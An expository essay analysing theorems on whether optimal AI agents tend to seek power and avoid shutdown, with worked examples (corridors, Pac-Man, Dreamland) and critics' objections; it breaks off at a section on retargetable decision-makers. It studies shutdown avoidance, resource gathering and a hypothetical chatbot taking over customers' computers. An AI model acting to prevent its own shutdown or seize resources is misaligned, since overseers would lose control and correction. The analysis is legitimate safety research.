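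Over time, too, most goals can favor keeping options open at each choice while very few favor doing so to the end. The LessWrong post *From single choice to successive choices* describes the result as one about a single choice. Imagine a corridor with ten doors, each leading to a room the robot can't leave, and another such room at the far end. If the robot cares only about where it ends up, then at every door, walking on is best for at least half of each orbit. If the rewards all differ, walking on is best at the first door for ten elevenths of the orbit, but walking past every door is best for only the one eleventh in which the far room has the highest reward.

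Finally, the count gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, since designers usually try to write a good reward function, but they add that it may still be hard to find the members that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. If a designer wants a robot that shuts down and nearly always picks rewards that favor Off, the count is still correct but a poor guide to what that robot will do. Thorstad, who calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model, puts "most" in quotation marks. Whether we can learn much about real agents from permutations is a separate question.

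### When the reward function is known

Turner and colleagues claim that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the agent's goal. Their theorems allow a distribution that puts all its probability on one reward function, so the results also apply to individual reward functions.

Proposition 6.9 shows that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favor going right as favor going left, but it doesn't determine which is optimal for a particular reward function. If we know that the robot's rewards are 0.8 in Off, 0.2 in Room A and 0.5 in Room B, we can calculate that a farsighted robot should shut itself down. The proposition might still matter to someone who worries about having assigned these rewards to the wrong states, because it covers the other possible assignments.

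What holds for most of an orbit is guaranteed to hold for a particular distribution only if the orbit has one member. This happens, for example, when each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, because permuting the states then leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Under such a distribution, going right on the four-state map is at least as likely to be optimal as going left. For a single known reward function, the orbit has one member only if every state has the same reward, in which case every action is optimal.

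## Discount rates and the avoidance of shutdown

On the four-state map, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the untied members of every orbit, whatever the discount rate. This guarantee holds because the robot can settle in Room A as soon as it arrives, just as it would in Off. Suppose instead that survival involves a delay. From Start, the robot can go straight to Off, which it can't leave, or enter a corridor. On the next step it must move from the corridor to one of nine rooms, where it stays forever.

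The robot must spend one step in the corridor before it reaches any room, so no path to a room is a copy of the path to Off. Proposition 6.9 therefore doesn't apply, and whether the robot avoids shutdown depends on how much it discounts future reward.

### A corridor and nine rooms

Let each state's reward be an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Let C be the reward in the corridor and M the highest reward among the nine rooms. Leaving out the reward at Start, which the robot gets either way, going to Off is worth γR(Off)/(1 − γ). Going through the corridor to the best room is worth γC + γ²M/(1 − γ). If we multiply both by (1 − γ)/γ, we find that shutdown is optimal when

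R(Off) ≥ (1 − γ)C + γM

As γ nears 0, the right-hand side depends only on the corridor's reward, C. R(Off) and C are drawn from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be higher, and shutdown is optimal for half of reward functions. As γ nears 1, the right-hand side depends only on the highest room reward, so shutdown is optimal only if R(Off) exceeds the rewards of all nine rooms. Each of the ten places is equally likely to have the highest reward, so this happens for one reward function in ten.

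If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, we can also calculate the share of reward functions for which shutdown is optimal at intermediate values of γ. A uniform draw exceeds a number x between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − x, so the share is one minus the average of the right-hand side. The corridor's reward averages 1/2 and the best room's averages 9/10, so the share is 1/2 − 2γ/5. This is 30% at γ = 0.5 and 14% at γ = 0.9.

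The two limits hide some movement in both directions:

| Reward in Off | Share of reward functions | Best choice as γ nears 0 | Best choice as γ nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the corridor and every room | 10/110 | shutdown | shutdown |
| Above the corridor, below the best room | 45/110 | shutdown | survival |
| Below the corridor, above every room | 1/110 | survival | shutdown |
| Below the corridor and the best room | 54/110 | survival | survival |

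Of every 110 reward functions, farsightedness changes the best choice from shutdown to survival for 45 and from survival to shutdown for one. The choice switches to survival when the corridor has less reward than Off but the best room has more. If Off has reward 0.95, the corridor 0 and the best room 1, survival becomes optimal only when γ exceeds 0.95. Every reward function has some discount rate above which its optimal policies stop changing, but no single rate below 1 is high enough for all of them.

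Entering the corridor seeks more POWER than shutting down at every discount rate, since with uniform rewards the corridor has POWER 9/10 and Off has 1/2. Yet a very shortsighted robot is no more likely to enter the corridor than to shut down. In an earlier version of their paper, Turner and colleagues describe a map where the option with less POWER is optimal more often. The robot can enter a dead end immediately, or pass through two other states and then choose between two where it can stay. They use a discount rate of 0.12 and a reward distribution with a long tail of low values. The longer route earns a weighted average of several draws, and under this distribution a single draw beats such an average slightly more than half the time. The paper gives the probability that the dead end is optimal as about 91%, but a direct calculation gives about 51%.

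### Where average-optimal agents end up

Turner and colleagues remove the effect of delays by looking at average-optimal policies, which maximize long-run average reward. The rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect this average, because it is taken over infinitely many steps.

The options of such an agent are called recurrent state distributions (RSDs). To find one, take a visit distribution, multiply it by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1, and let γ approach 1. The result is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. On the four-state map, the RSDs from Start are:

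| Path from Start | Start | Off | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in Room A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass through A, stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The step at Start no longer counts, and neither does the step in Room A on the way to Room B. The first three rows describe one-state cycles, in which the agent stays in one state forever. Alternating is again dominated. The corridor map has ten RSDs, one for Off and one for each room, and none includes the corridor.

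Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs that the agent can reach from the same state. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, in the same sense as before, and the states visited in these two sets don't appear in any other non-dominated RSD available from that state. The second condition ensures that swapping rewards between the two sets leaves the agent's other long-run options unchanged. Under these conditions, average-optimal policies favor the larger set at least as much as the smaller one for most reward functions. If the larger set also has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse statement fails.

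This is easier to apply than Proposition 6.9 because only the places where the paths end have to match, not the whole paths. Going through a corridor of any length to a room now counts as a copy of going straight to Off.

Corollary 6.14 covers the case where the smaller set is a single one-state cycle. If the agent can stay forever in state x or in some other state y, then for most reward functions average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than x. As before, the proof uses a swap. Exchanging the rewards of x and y turns each reward function for which x is strictly best into a different one for which it isn't. If there is a third state where the agent can stay forever, the reverse statement fails.

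One such swap guarantees only that at least half of the untied reward functions in each orbit favor survival. On the corridor map, however, Off can swap rewards with any of nine rooms, so every reward function that favors Off has nine counterparts that favor a room. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives the general rule that if survival offers n separate copies of what dying offers, survival is average-optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit. In a note added later, its author calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because real policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals.

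### From ending up to shutting down

Corollary 6.14 concerns only where agents end up. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the center of a room. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to stay there forever, but it does not limit how often they pass through.

Shutdown is different because an agent can't leave a terminal state, so it can end up elsewhere only if it never shuts down. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The result applies only if the agent has some way to reach another lasting outcome.

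In the earlier corridor with ten doors, each door led to a different room, and walking past them all was optimal for only one eleventh of the orbit. Suppose instead that the agent repeatedly gets the chance to enter the same shutdown state. If some other outcome is better under its reward function and stays within reach, shutting down is suboptimal every time. So avoiding shutdown is optimal for the same reward functions at the last opportunity as at the first.

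The earlier version of the paper includes a map with eleven states in which the agent can stay forever, one of which represents shutdown. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, avoiding shutdown is optimal for ten elevenths of reward functions as γ nears 1. Turner and colleagues add that if the agent would be shut down unless it prevented this, prevention would be optimal for the same share of reward functions, "no matter how complex the preventative action".

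That holds only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the corridor to the nine rooms is k steps long, with a separate uniform reward at each step. The share of reward functions for which shutdown is optimal is then 1/2 − 2γᵏ/5. At γ = 0.99, this is about 14% for ten steps and 35% for a hundred. Both figures approach 10% as γ nears 1, but the longer corridor requires a γ closer to 1 to get equally near 10%.

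### Pac-Man and the game-over screen

Turner and colleagues also illustrate the corollary with Pac-Man. They keep the rules of the game but drop its score, so that the reward function can be anything. As in the simpler version, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he enters a terminal state, a game-over screen that shows the final position. If he goes another way, he can reach thousands of RSDs that he can't reach by going left, including game-over screens in later levels and endless loops around the maze. So for most reward functions, average-optimal policies don't go left.

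The result depends on what the game-over screen shows. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner what would happen if every game ended with the same blank "game over" message. Turner replied that average-optimal agents then wouldn't necessarily tend to stay alive. If every game eventually ends on that screen, the long-run average reward is the reward of that screen however well Pac-Man plays, so all policies score the same. Filan said this made such agents a bad model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed, and suggested looking at agents that care a great deal about the future but still discount it.

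Suppose Pac-Man can go to the final screen now, or first spend one step in any of nine rooms and then go to the same screen. Surviving for that extra step is worthwhile whenever the best room has a higher reward than the screen. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, this holds for 90% of reward functions at every discount rate between 0 and 1. An agent is indifferent only if it ignores all rewards received before the final screen.

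The other worry is that someone could choose the states to get the answer they want, for example by treating death by the red ghost as a huge number of different terminal states that look alike to us. *MDPs are not subjective* accepts that if there really were that many, optimal policies would tend to die immediately. On the corridor map, replacing Off with ninety separate shutdown states, any of which the robot could choose, would make shutdown optimal for ten elevenths of reward functions as γ nears 1. But according to the post, the number of states can be checked, because it depends on how designers encode the agent's observations and actions. In Pac-Man, death by that ghost leads to one screen, and no reward function over screens can distinguish between hidden versions of it. This is a good answer for a video game, but for a machine in the world it means that the result depends on design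 details the theorem doesn't supply.

### Discount rates just below 1

Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 apply to average-optimal policies, which correspond to a discount rate of 1. A policy can be average-optimal without being optimal at any lower rate. On the three-room map, for example, going north first is average-optimal for every reward function, because the robot can still reach all three rooms and the detour doesn't affect its long-run average reward. At discount rates just below 1, with uniformly distributed rewards, going north first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

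Part of the result extends to discount rates below 1 because POWER changes continuously with the rate. If one action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so at rates close enough to 1. But an action that seeks more POWER can still be a detour. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between average-optimal policies and optimal policies at rates near 1 to future work.

Their earlier version did connect the limit to discount rates near 1, for a narrower class of rewards. When rewards are independent, identically distributed and continuous, the probability that an option is optimal changes continuously with γ. An option that is strictly more likely to be optimal in the limit therefore remains so at rates close enough to 1, as in the corridor map. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a related result for agents offered shutdown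 in a situation outside their training. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its reward with that of a recurrent state makes shutdown suboptimal once γ passes a threshold below 1.

### The conjecture about resources

Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that farsighted optimal agents tend to gather resources as a means to power, at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that they suggest this "without extended argument", although they need some such link to get from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people.

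In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) argues informally that an agent with $1,000,000 and two years should be able to reach a much larger set of terminal states than an agent with $1,000 and two months. Extending this reasoning, he speculates that control of nearly all resources would open up an enormous set of outcomes, so optimal policies would tend to seek such control.

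This works only if more outcomes require the larger sum than don't. Suppose there are a hundred lasting outcomes and ninety of them require $1,000,000. If the rewards all differ, a sufficiently farsighted agent should raise the money for 90% of the reward functions in each orbit. If only thirty outcomes require it, the agent needs the money for 30% of them, even though having it would increase the number of outcomes within reach from seventy to a hundred. Turner's argument makes the first case plausible, but it doesn't establish the count or the symmetries that the theorem requires.

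The theorems in this part of the thesis concern a single agent, so the claim that seeking POWER harms others needs a separate argument. Turner reasons that resources are finite and that people want them for purposes that conflict with most possible reward functions. However, he writes that "we do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

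## Rewards over states, actions and whole histories

The theorems rely on swapping rewards between states, which assumes that a goal assigns a number to each state. A goal could also assign numbers to actions, or to everything the agent has done and seen. The share of goals that favor shutdown can then change completely, even in the same environment.

### Eight action sequences, five screens

Suppose a machine makes three choices. First it shuts down or stays on, and then it enters two digits, each 0 or 1. If it stayed on, its screen ends up showing the two digits. If it shut down, the screen stays blank whatever it enters.

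| What the goal gives numbers to | Possibilities after shutting down | Possibilities after staying on | Share of permutations for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The final screen | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |

These shares assume that the numbers all differ, so that each possibility is best equally often. For action sequences, we can also swap "shut down, 0, 1" with "stay on, 0, 1", and do the same for the other three pairs. This turns every goal that favors shutting down into one that favors staying on, and vice versa.

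Suppose a goal gives 1 for ending with 01 on the screen and 0 for anything else. The machine should stay on and enter 01 whether we treat this goal as a rule about screens or about action sequences, but that choice changes which other goals we compare it with. If we treat it as a rule about screens, its orbit has five members, and four of them favor staying on. If we treat it as a rule about action sequences, its orbit has eight members, and four of them favor shutting down. One of those four gives 1 for shutting down and then entering 01 on a dead screen. No rule about final screens can express that goal, because all four shutdown sequences end with the same blank screen.

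The even split also requires the machine to keep choosing digits after it shuts down. If shutdown ends the sequence, only one action sequence begins with shutting down, and the share is 1/5 again. Turner made a similar point to a critic who had imagined an environment that logs every action. He said that a dead robot can't affect what a security camera records, so the split would be even only if the log kept recording the robot's choices after shutdown. The critic answered that "shutdown" might mean confining the robot's motors to a box while its program keeps issuing commands, and the counterexample does work in that case.

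### Histories of observations

A goal can also depend on everything the agent observes but not on what it does. Suppose the screen shows only the latest digit, and the machine enters 49 digits after its first choice.

| What the goal gives numbers to | Possibilities after shutting down | Possibilities after staying on | Share of permutations for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of actions | 2⁴⁹ | 2⁴⁹ | 1/2 |
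| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 2⁴⁹ | about 1 in 563 trillion |
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

Turner found the same pattern for deterministic environments in general: instrumental convergence is absent for goals over action-observation histories, strong for goals over observation histories, and moderate for rewards over states. In his example, an agent flips one pixel of a 100 × 100 image at each of 50 steps, but one particular first flip disables it. Only one observation history is possible after that flip, compared with 10¹⁹⁶ after any other first flip.

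Rewards over states fall between rewards over actions and rewards over whole histories because they add up over time. For an average-optimal agent, only where it can end up matters, and there are far fewer places to end up than ways to get there. The most extreme figures therefore apply to goals that can rank any two histories in either order, which is much more freedom than a reward function over states allows.

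### Coherent preferences

Some arguments about advanced AI start from coherence instead of reward. An agent's preferences are coherent in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) if they satisfy a few axioms. One is transitivity, which means an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The VNM theorem shows that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function. The theorem does not by itself show that a coherent machine will pursue goals, and therefore power.

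AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains why this doesn't follow, crediting the researcher Rohin Shah. Any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent might have a utility function that ranks that history highest. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch is maximizing a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it sends only twitch commands. Breaking its arm wouldn't lower its utility, which depends only on the commands it sends. If its utility depended on how much its arm moved, it would have a reason to protect its motors.

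Turner's post *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* connects this point to the theorems. It defines the orbit of a preference ordering much as before. Permuting an ordering means relabeling its outcomes, so an agent that ranked the blank screen first and 01 second might now rank 01 first and the blank screen second. By the main lemma, relabeling the outcomes in a coherent ordering relabels its utility function in the same way, for the same reason that permuting rewards and visit times together leaves a path's value unchanged.

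So each member of the ordering's orbit corresponds to a member of the utility function's orbit, and the two prefer the same options. The proportion of coherent orderings that favor staying on therefore equals the proportion of utility functions that do. The post concludes that coherence is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive in settings where the theorems apply, but "tells you nothing" about the agent's behavior if its preferences are over action-observation histories.

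The first half of that conclusion needs an extra assumption. Suppose an incoherent machine would pick its first action by tossing a coin. If a coherent machine has preferences over the five final screens, and every ordering is equally likely, learning that a machine is coherent raises the probability that it stays on from 1/2 to 4/5. If its preferences are over action sequences instead, the probability stays at 1/2. The VNM axioms hold in both cases, so whether coherence is evidence that the machine stays on depends on what the preferences are about and how likely we think each ordering is.

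### Goals built from features

Nobody could choose a separate number for each of a trillion states. Designers reward things they can measure, such as the dots Pac-Man eats, and most permutations of such a score would be patternless lists that nobody would write. For this reason, Turner also considers utilities that are weighted sums of features:

u(outcome) = α₁ × feature₁ + α₂ × feature₂ + …

The permutations now move the weights α among the features.

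In one example, a robot can go left and end up on a triangle or an unmarked square, or go right and end up on a circle, a star or an unmarked square. If each of the five places has its own reward, going right is best for 3/5 of the possible orderings of the rewards. If the reward depends only on the shape, and the three shapes have different positive weights, going right is best unless the triangle has the highest weight, so it is best for 2/3 of the orderings of the weights.

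Features can also weaken the tendency. Suppose there are a thousand lasting outcomes in which the agent is alive and one in which it is dead. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", swapping their weights turns a reward function that favors staying alive into one that favors dying, so the two kinds of reward function are evenly split.

A proposition in Turner's thesis gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Let φ be a swap of states that turns every option on the left into one on the right, and let F(x) be the features of option x. We need a swap ψ of features such that

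ψ(F(x)) = F(φ(x))

In words, reading off the features and then swapping them must give the same result as swapping the states and then reading off the features. If x is an option on the left, then φ(x) is an option on the right, and swapping the features of x gives the features of φ(x). The features of the options on the right therefore include a swapped copy of those on the left, so the earlier proof applies to the weights. Turner conjectures that this also works when there are several copies.

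A map can be symmetrical and still fail the condition. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0). To the left it can reach (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and to the right (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The features are the robot's two coordinates. If both weights are −1, the robot should go left. Swapping the weights changes nothing, so every member of this orbit favors left. If both weights are 1, every member of the corresponding orbit favors right.

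Turner finds the same dependence on signs in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a good enough training process produces an agent that gathers that resource. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, after which winning or losing doesn't affect its reward. Rearranging the weights doesn't change this, because they all stay negative. A reader objected that an agent with a huge starting stock might have to build up its base, or cripple its opponent, before it could get rid of everything. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games, but said it wouldn't in StarCraft II with its normal starting resources.

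Turner and Tadepalli's theorem lets the user specify a set of plausible goals and counts only the members of each orbit that lie within it. The theorem requires every permutation used in the proof to turn a plausible goal into another plausible goal. If designers might reward the blank screen or any of the other four, the count from the first example still holds. If they would only ever reward the blank screen, there is no other plausible goal to swap it with.

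### Which goals are realistic?

Repeatable rewards give a machine a reason to stay on only if it has to be running to earn them. People who think the theorems are informative about real machines usually argue that the goals we specify are simple and reward things that can happen repeatedly. Pac-Man's score, for example, rises with each dot eaten, so staying alive brings in more points. But a reward of 1 for every second the machine spends switched off is just as simple and repeatable, and it gives the machine no reason to stay on.

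Simplicity alone also doesn't favor goals defined over states. "Always choose the first action on the list" is a very short rule, and it doesn't encourage survival. Turner pointed out that a short goal over action histories can make any given action optimal, so he didn't expect a preference for simple goals to restore convergence for goals of this kind.

One attempt to repair the count gives each goal a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose a goal that favors shutdown has N permuted versions that favor survival. A program for each version can consist of the original program plus instructions for finding its permutation. Specifying one of the N versions takes about log₂ N bits, which divides its probability by N. The N versions together are therefore guaranteed only about as much probability as the original, before we count the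 rest of the instructions. If these take another 100 bits, the guaranteed probability shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The survival goals might still be more probable, because some of them may have shorter programs of their own, but this doesn't follow from the permutation argument. The person who proposed the argument withdrew it after a critic raised this problem.

A better reason to expect goals about outcomes is that they are useful. Someone who buys a cleaning robot wants a clean room and doesn't care which motor commands produce it. Turner and Tadepalli say that decision procedures seem less worrying, but also less useful, if we can redirect them toward different actions and not toward different final outcomes. The post on VNM preferences adds an argument from alignment researcher John Wentworth that doesn't involve counting goals. Only a few of the things an agent can control nearby, such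 as its stock of resources, affect anything far away, so agents that want to influence distant events will compete for the same few things. This argument, too, applies only to agents that care about distant events.

Critics reply that the results depend on the choice of class of goals. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes one critic who imagines a student recording every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, POWER is equal everywhere. The critics are right about the theorems, since the same machine gave 1/2, 1/3 or one in 563 trillion depending on what its goals ranked. But some classes may still be more realistic than others.

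Chatbots are a useful test case because their actions are the words they write. A score for a whole conversation is formally a reward over an action history, the class of rewards without instrumental convergence. Yet if a grader checks only whether the final answer is correct, thousands of different conversations get the same score. The differences between histories that matter are therefore those that change the score, and one can identify them by examining the grader.

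Current training methods differ in whether they reward only outcomes or also consider the path to them. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study agents that do things like make phone calls for people. They argue that rewarding only outcomes can't express rules such as calling only during business hours, and that breaking these rules often makes the agent look more successful. Their method rewards the outcome but also applies penalties based on the path the agent took.

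In the example with five screens, we can calculate how much a path penalty might help. Draw each screen's utility uniformly between 0 and 1, and subtract a penalty p, also between 0 and 1, if the machine stays on. Shutdown is then best with probability

p + (1 − p⁵)/5

This is 20% with no penalty, about 50% when p = 0.3, and 100% when p = 1. A penalty on the right action can therefore cancel the advantage of having more outcomes, but the designer has to know in advance which action to penalize.

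## What the environment must look like

The theorems restrict the environment as well as the goal. Turner and colleagues prove them for environments that meet four conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agent observes the whole state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action.
- One set of options contains an exact copy of another.
- Swapping rewards between the two sets doesn't affect the agent's other prospects.

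The third condition is the hardest to meet. Turner and colleagues expect many of the environments researchers use to contain such copies, because people build these environments from repeated parts. For example, suppose a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, and its position consists of a room number and a place within the room. Swapping two room numbers then turns the lasting outcomes in one room into those in the other. Turner has acknowledged that randomly generated environments are unlikely to have such symmetries.

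### How chance breaks a copy

If the floor of the four-state map becomes slippery, a robot in the rooms picks a room at every step but lands in the one it didn't pick 10% of the time. If it always picks Room A, it spends 90% of its time there and 10% in Room B. A robot in Off still spends all its time there. Swapping states can't turn 100% in one state into a 90/10 split, so the right side no longer contains a copy of the left.

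This can reverse the result. Consider a goal that gives 0 to one state and 1 to the other three, so that the robot only wants to stay out of one place. This orbit has four members, with the following long-run average rewards:

| State with reward 0 | Going left | Going right, dry floor | Going right, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Room A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
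| Room B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

On the dry floor, going right is best for one member of the orbit and ties for three. On the slippery floor, shutdown is best for two members and going right for one, because only shutdown is sure to avoid a bad room. The claim that going right is best for most reward functions is now false, since it has to hold in every orbit and fails in this one. But the overall tendency barely changes. If rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, going right is best for about 63% of reward functions, compared with 67% on the dry floor.

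Randomness is not a problem if it is the same on both sides. If Off were also a pair of rooms with a 10% chance of slipping, there would again be a copy. Even a small difference, such as 11% on one side and 10% on the other, would mean there was no copy.

A critic raised the same problem for Pac-Man in an online discussion in 2021. If at least one ghost always moves at random, and its position is part of the state, no policy can reach any particular later screen with certainty. Dying immediately does lead to one particular screen with certainty, so no option that keeps Pac-Man alive matches it. The Pac-Man result therefore depends on the ghosts being predictable enough.

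### The search for a simple description

The same critic had spent more than 40 hours on successive versions of the paper, and complained mainly that it gave no simple description of the environments it covers and didn't explain why they were worth proving things about. The critic counted about 19 nontrivial definitions and advised people not to cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk.

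Turner disagreed with most of this. He said the paper was careful not to overclaim, and he could nearly always apply the theorems to new environments he thought of. His examples included tic-tac-toe and SafeLife, a grid game in which an agent can irreversibly destroy patterns of cells. But he agreed that readers needed a plainer account of when the theorems apply.

Another participant suggested that the theorems cover environments where, from some state, one action leads to more long-run behaviors than another. That description is simple but too broad, as one of the critic's counterexamples shows. In it, a car on a one-way street can stay where it is or move forward, and there are five places where it can stop for good, the last of which counts as shutdown. At the first place, staying keeps all five places available, and moving on leaves only four. Yet if the car is farsighted and every place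 is equally likely to have the highest reward, moving on is optimal with probability 4/5. The probability is 3/4 at the second place and 2/3 at the third, so at each of these places moving on is optimal for most goals, even though it gives up POWER.

Turner replied that the theorems favor the action with more options only at a fork, where the outcomes of the two actions don't overlap. Shutdown was his standard example. A car that waits can still reach every place ahead, so the theorems don't favor waiting over moving on, but they correctly predict that most goals won't take the car all the way to the last place. Turner conceded that the paper should have said that the outcomes must not overlap. The later text does, and adds that such forks "seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions".

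The two also disagreed about the vase. The paper suggested at the time that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it. The critic proposed pairing each state with the vase whole with the same state with it broken. Swapping rewards within the pairs turns every goal that favors a whole vase into one that favors a broken vase, so goals that favor a whole vase are not a majority. Turner answered that he had meant only that most agents won't break the vase immediately, though they might break it later. He thought he was right about the immediate choice and the critic was right about final outcomes. The critic doubted even the claim about the immediate choice. The paper's current wording covers only that choice.

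A small example shows how both points can be right. Suppose the robot can smash the vase where it stands, or carry it next door and then either leave it whole or smash it there. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be best, a farsighted robot smashes the vase immediately for only a third of goals, but eventually breaks it for two thirds. If it makes no difference where the robot smashes the vase, the only two outcomes are whole and broken, and smashing it immediately is optimal for half of goals. So most goals lead the robot to spare the vase at first only if waiting gives it a further outcome to choose from, and even then it may end up breaking the vase for most goals.

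### What fixes the list of states

All these counts depend on what we treat as a separate state. According to *MDPs are not subjective*, designers settle this when they choose the agent's inputs and outputs. The inputs might be camera images and the outputs numbers from 1 to 10 that control motors. If the next input depends only on the current input and output, this choice and the workings of the world together determine the whole table of moves.

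A commenter objected that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the designer. Someone could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then offer no more outcomes than death. Turner replied that he wasn't claiming there is one correct encoding. He said that to predict how future agents will behave, we need only beliefs about which encodings designers will use and which rewards they will combine with each. On this view, people who disagree about the states are disagreeing about engineering, which they can investigate.

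A complicated world isn't enough to produce convergence. The critic who raised the vase problem also imagined a chatbot salesperson that operates in a world as detailed as ours and whose words keep appearing whatever happens to it. If the state always reveals everything the chatbot has written, POWER is the same in every state, as in the example of the blog that records every action. Turner agreed and concluded that there is no particular message that most goals would favor, because nothing in this world can increase or reduce what the chatbot can write.

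The critic answered that a chatbot rewarded for customers' payments might still earn the most reward by writing something that takes over their computers. This is compatible with Turner's conclusion, since the example involves a single goal and the theorems are about large sets of goals.

### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad uses the dependence on states to argue that the danger may be easy to remove. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside, it can stay in any state or move to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

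Suppose we replace Off on the original four-state map with a Dreamland of 18 states. The paths through Dreamland include a copy of the paths through the two rooms and many more, so Proposition 6.9 implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. If rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, a very farsighted robot should enter Dreamland for 90% of reward functions, because 18 of the 20 places where it could settle are there.

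Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we can avoid the threat by giving agents a Dreamland and teaching them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but if replacing shutdown with a huge network makes little difference to what agents do, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

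The best reply to the second half of the dilemma is to count outcomes only to the extent that the agent's goals distinguish between them. Suppose all 18 Dreamland states share one reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 like the reward of each room. Dreamland is then best for a third of reward functions, as Off was. If the best state in Dreamland is worth 0.05 more than this shared reward, the figure rises only to about 38%. Survival can still come out ahead on this count if it offers more outcomes that matter to the agent.

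But the same test applies to the rooms. If Rooms A and B also share a reward, the split between Dreamland and the rooms is even. So this reply preserves the counting argument by adding information that the map doesn't contain, namely which differences the agent's goals are likely to be about. Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes a good part of Thorstad's objection.

Dreamland works as a safety measure only if it is closed. A real Dreamland would run on a computer that somebody could switch off, so a farsighted agent that wanted to stay there would have a reason to secure the computer before entering.

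### Relaxing the conditions

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more generally but leave partially observable environments and "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

For near-copies, the original proof still gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each option on the left has a counterpart on the right whose long-run average reward, after the swap, is at most ε lower. If a reward function R favors the left by more than 2ε, then

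left(φR) ≤ right(R) + ε < left(R) − ε ≤ right(φR)

so the swapped version favors the right. On the slippery floor, ε is 0.1, so every goal that favors shutdown by more than 0.2 has a partner that favors survival. The two goals in the table that favored shutdown did so by only 0.1, which is why they could outvote the other side. A theorem about near-copies therefore has to leave out goals that are almost indifferent.

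Partial observability can remove options. Suppose that when the robot goes right, a coin toss decides which room it enters, and it can then stay there or cross permanently to the other room. If it can see where it is, it settles in the better room. If the rooms look identical and it has no other clues, staying and crossing both give it an even chance of each room. With rewards drawn uniformly, going right is then best for half of reward functions instead of two thirds. Turner and Tadepalli avoid assuming full observability by placing their condition on how the agent makes decisions, but one then has to show that the agent's decisions meet it.

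The definition of "most" compares how many reward functions in an orbit fall on each side. If the state space is infinite, both numbers can be infinite, and comparing them no longer shows which side has the majority. Tarsney uses a different framework, with arbitrary utilities over final outcomes, but his decision trees are also finite.

*The Veto Variable*, from September 2026, still relies on the earlier theorems. It names two settings in which researchers have proved results about power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetry assumptions, and learned goals under assumptions about training.

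Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions and treat every possible table of moves as equally likely. They prove that seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward function gives exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. With four states and two actions, this is 4 bits, enough to single out one of the 16 policies. Each policy is therefore equally likely to be the optimal one before we know the environment. Agents might still avoid traps in most of these environments, but the action that avoids the trap differs from one environment to the next. Any tendency to favor a particular action therefore has to come from the structure of the environment, not from optimality alone.

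None of these results fully describes the structure required. The copy conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since most reward functions on the corridor map favored survival at intermediate discount rates even though no copy existed. In his thesis, Turner conjectures that in deterministic environments, one action can be more likely to be optimal than another only if some reward function's optimal policy changes with the discount rate. He proves this only for states from which no option is dominated.

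## Retargetable decision-makers beyond optimal policies

Most of the results so far assume that the agent finds the best policy for its reward function, which real training does not guarantee. Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument often works without this assumption.

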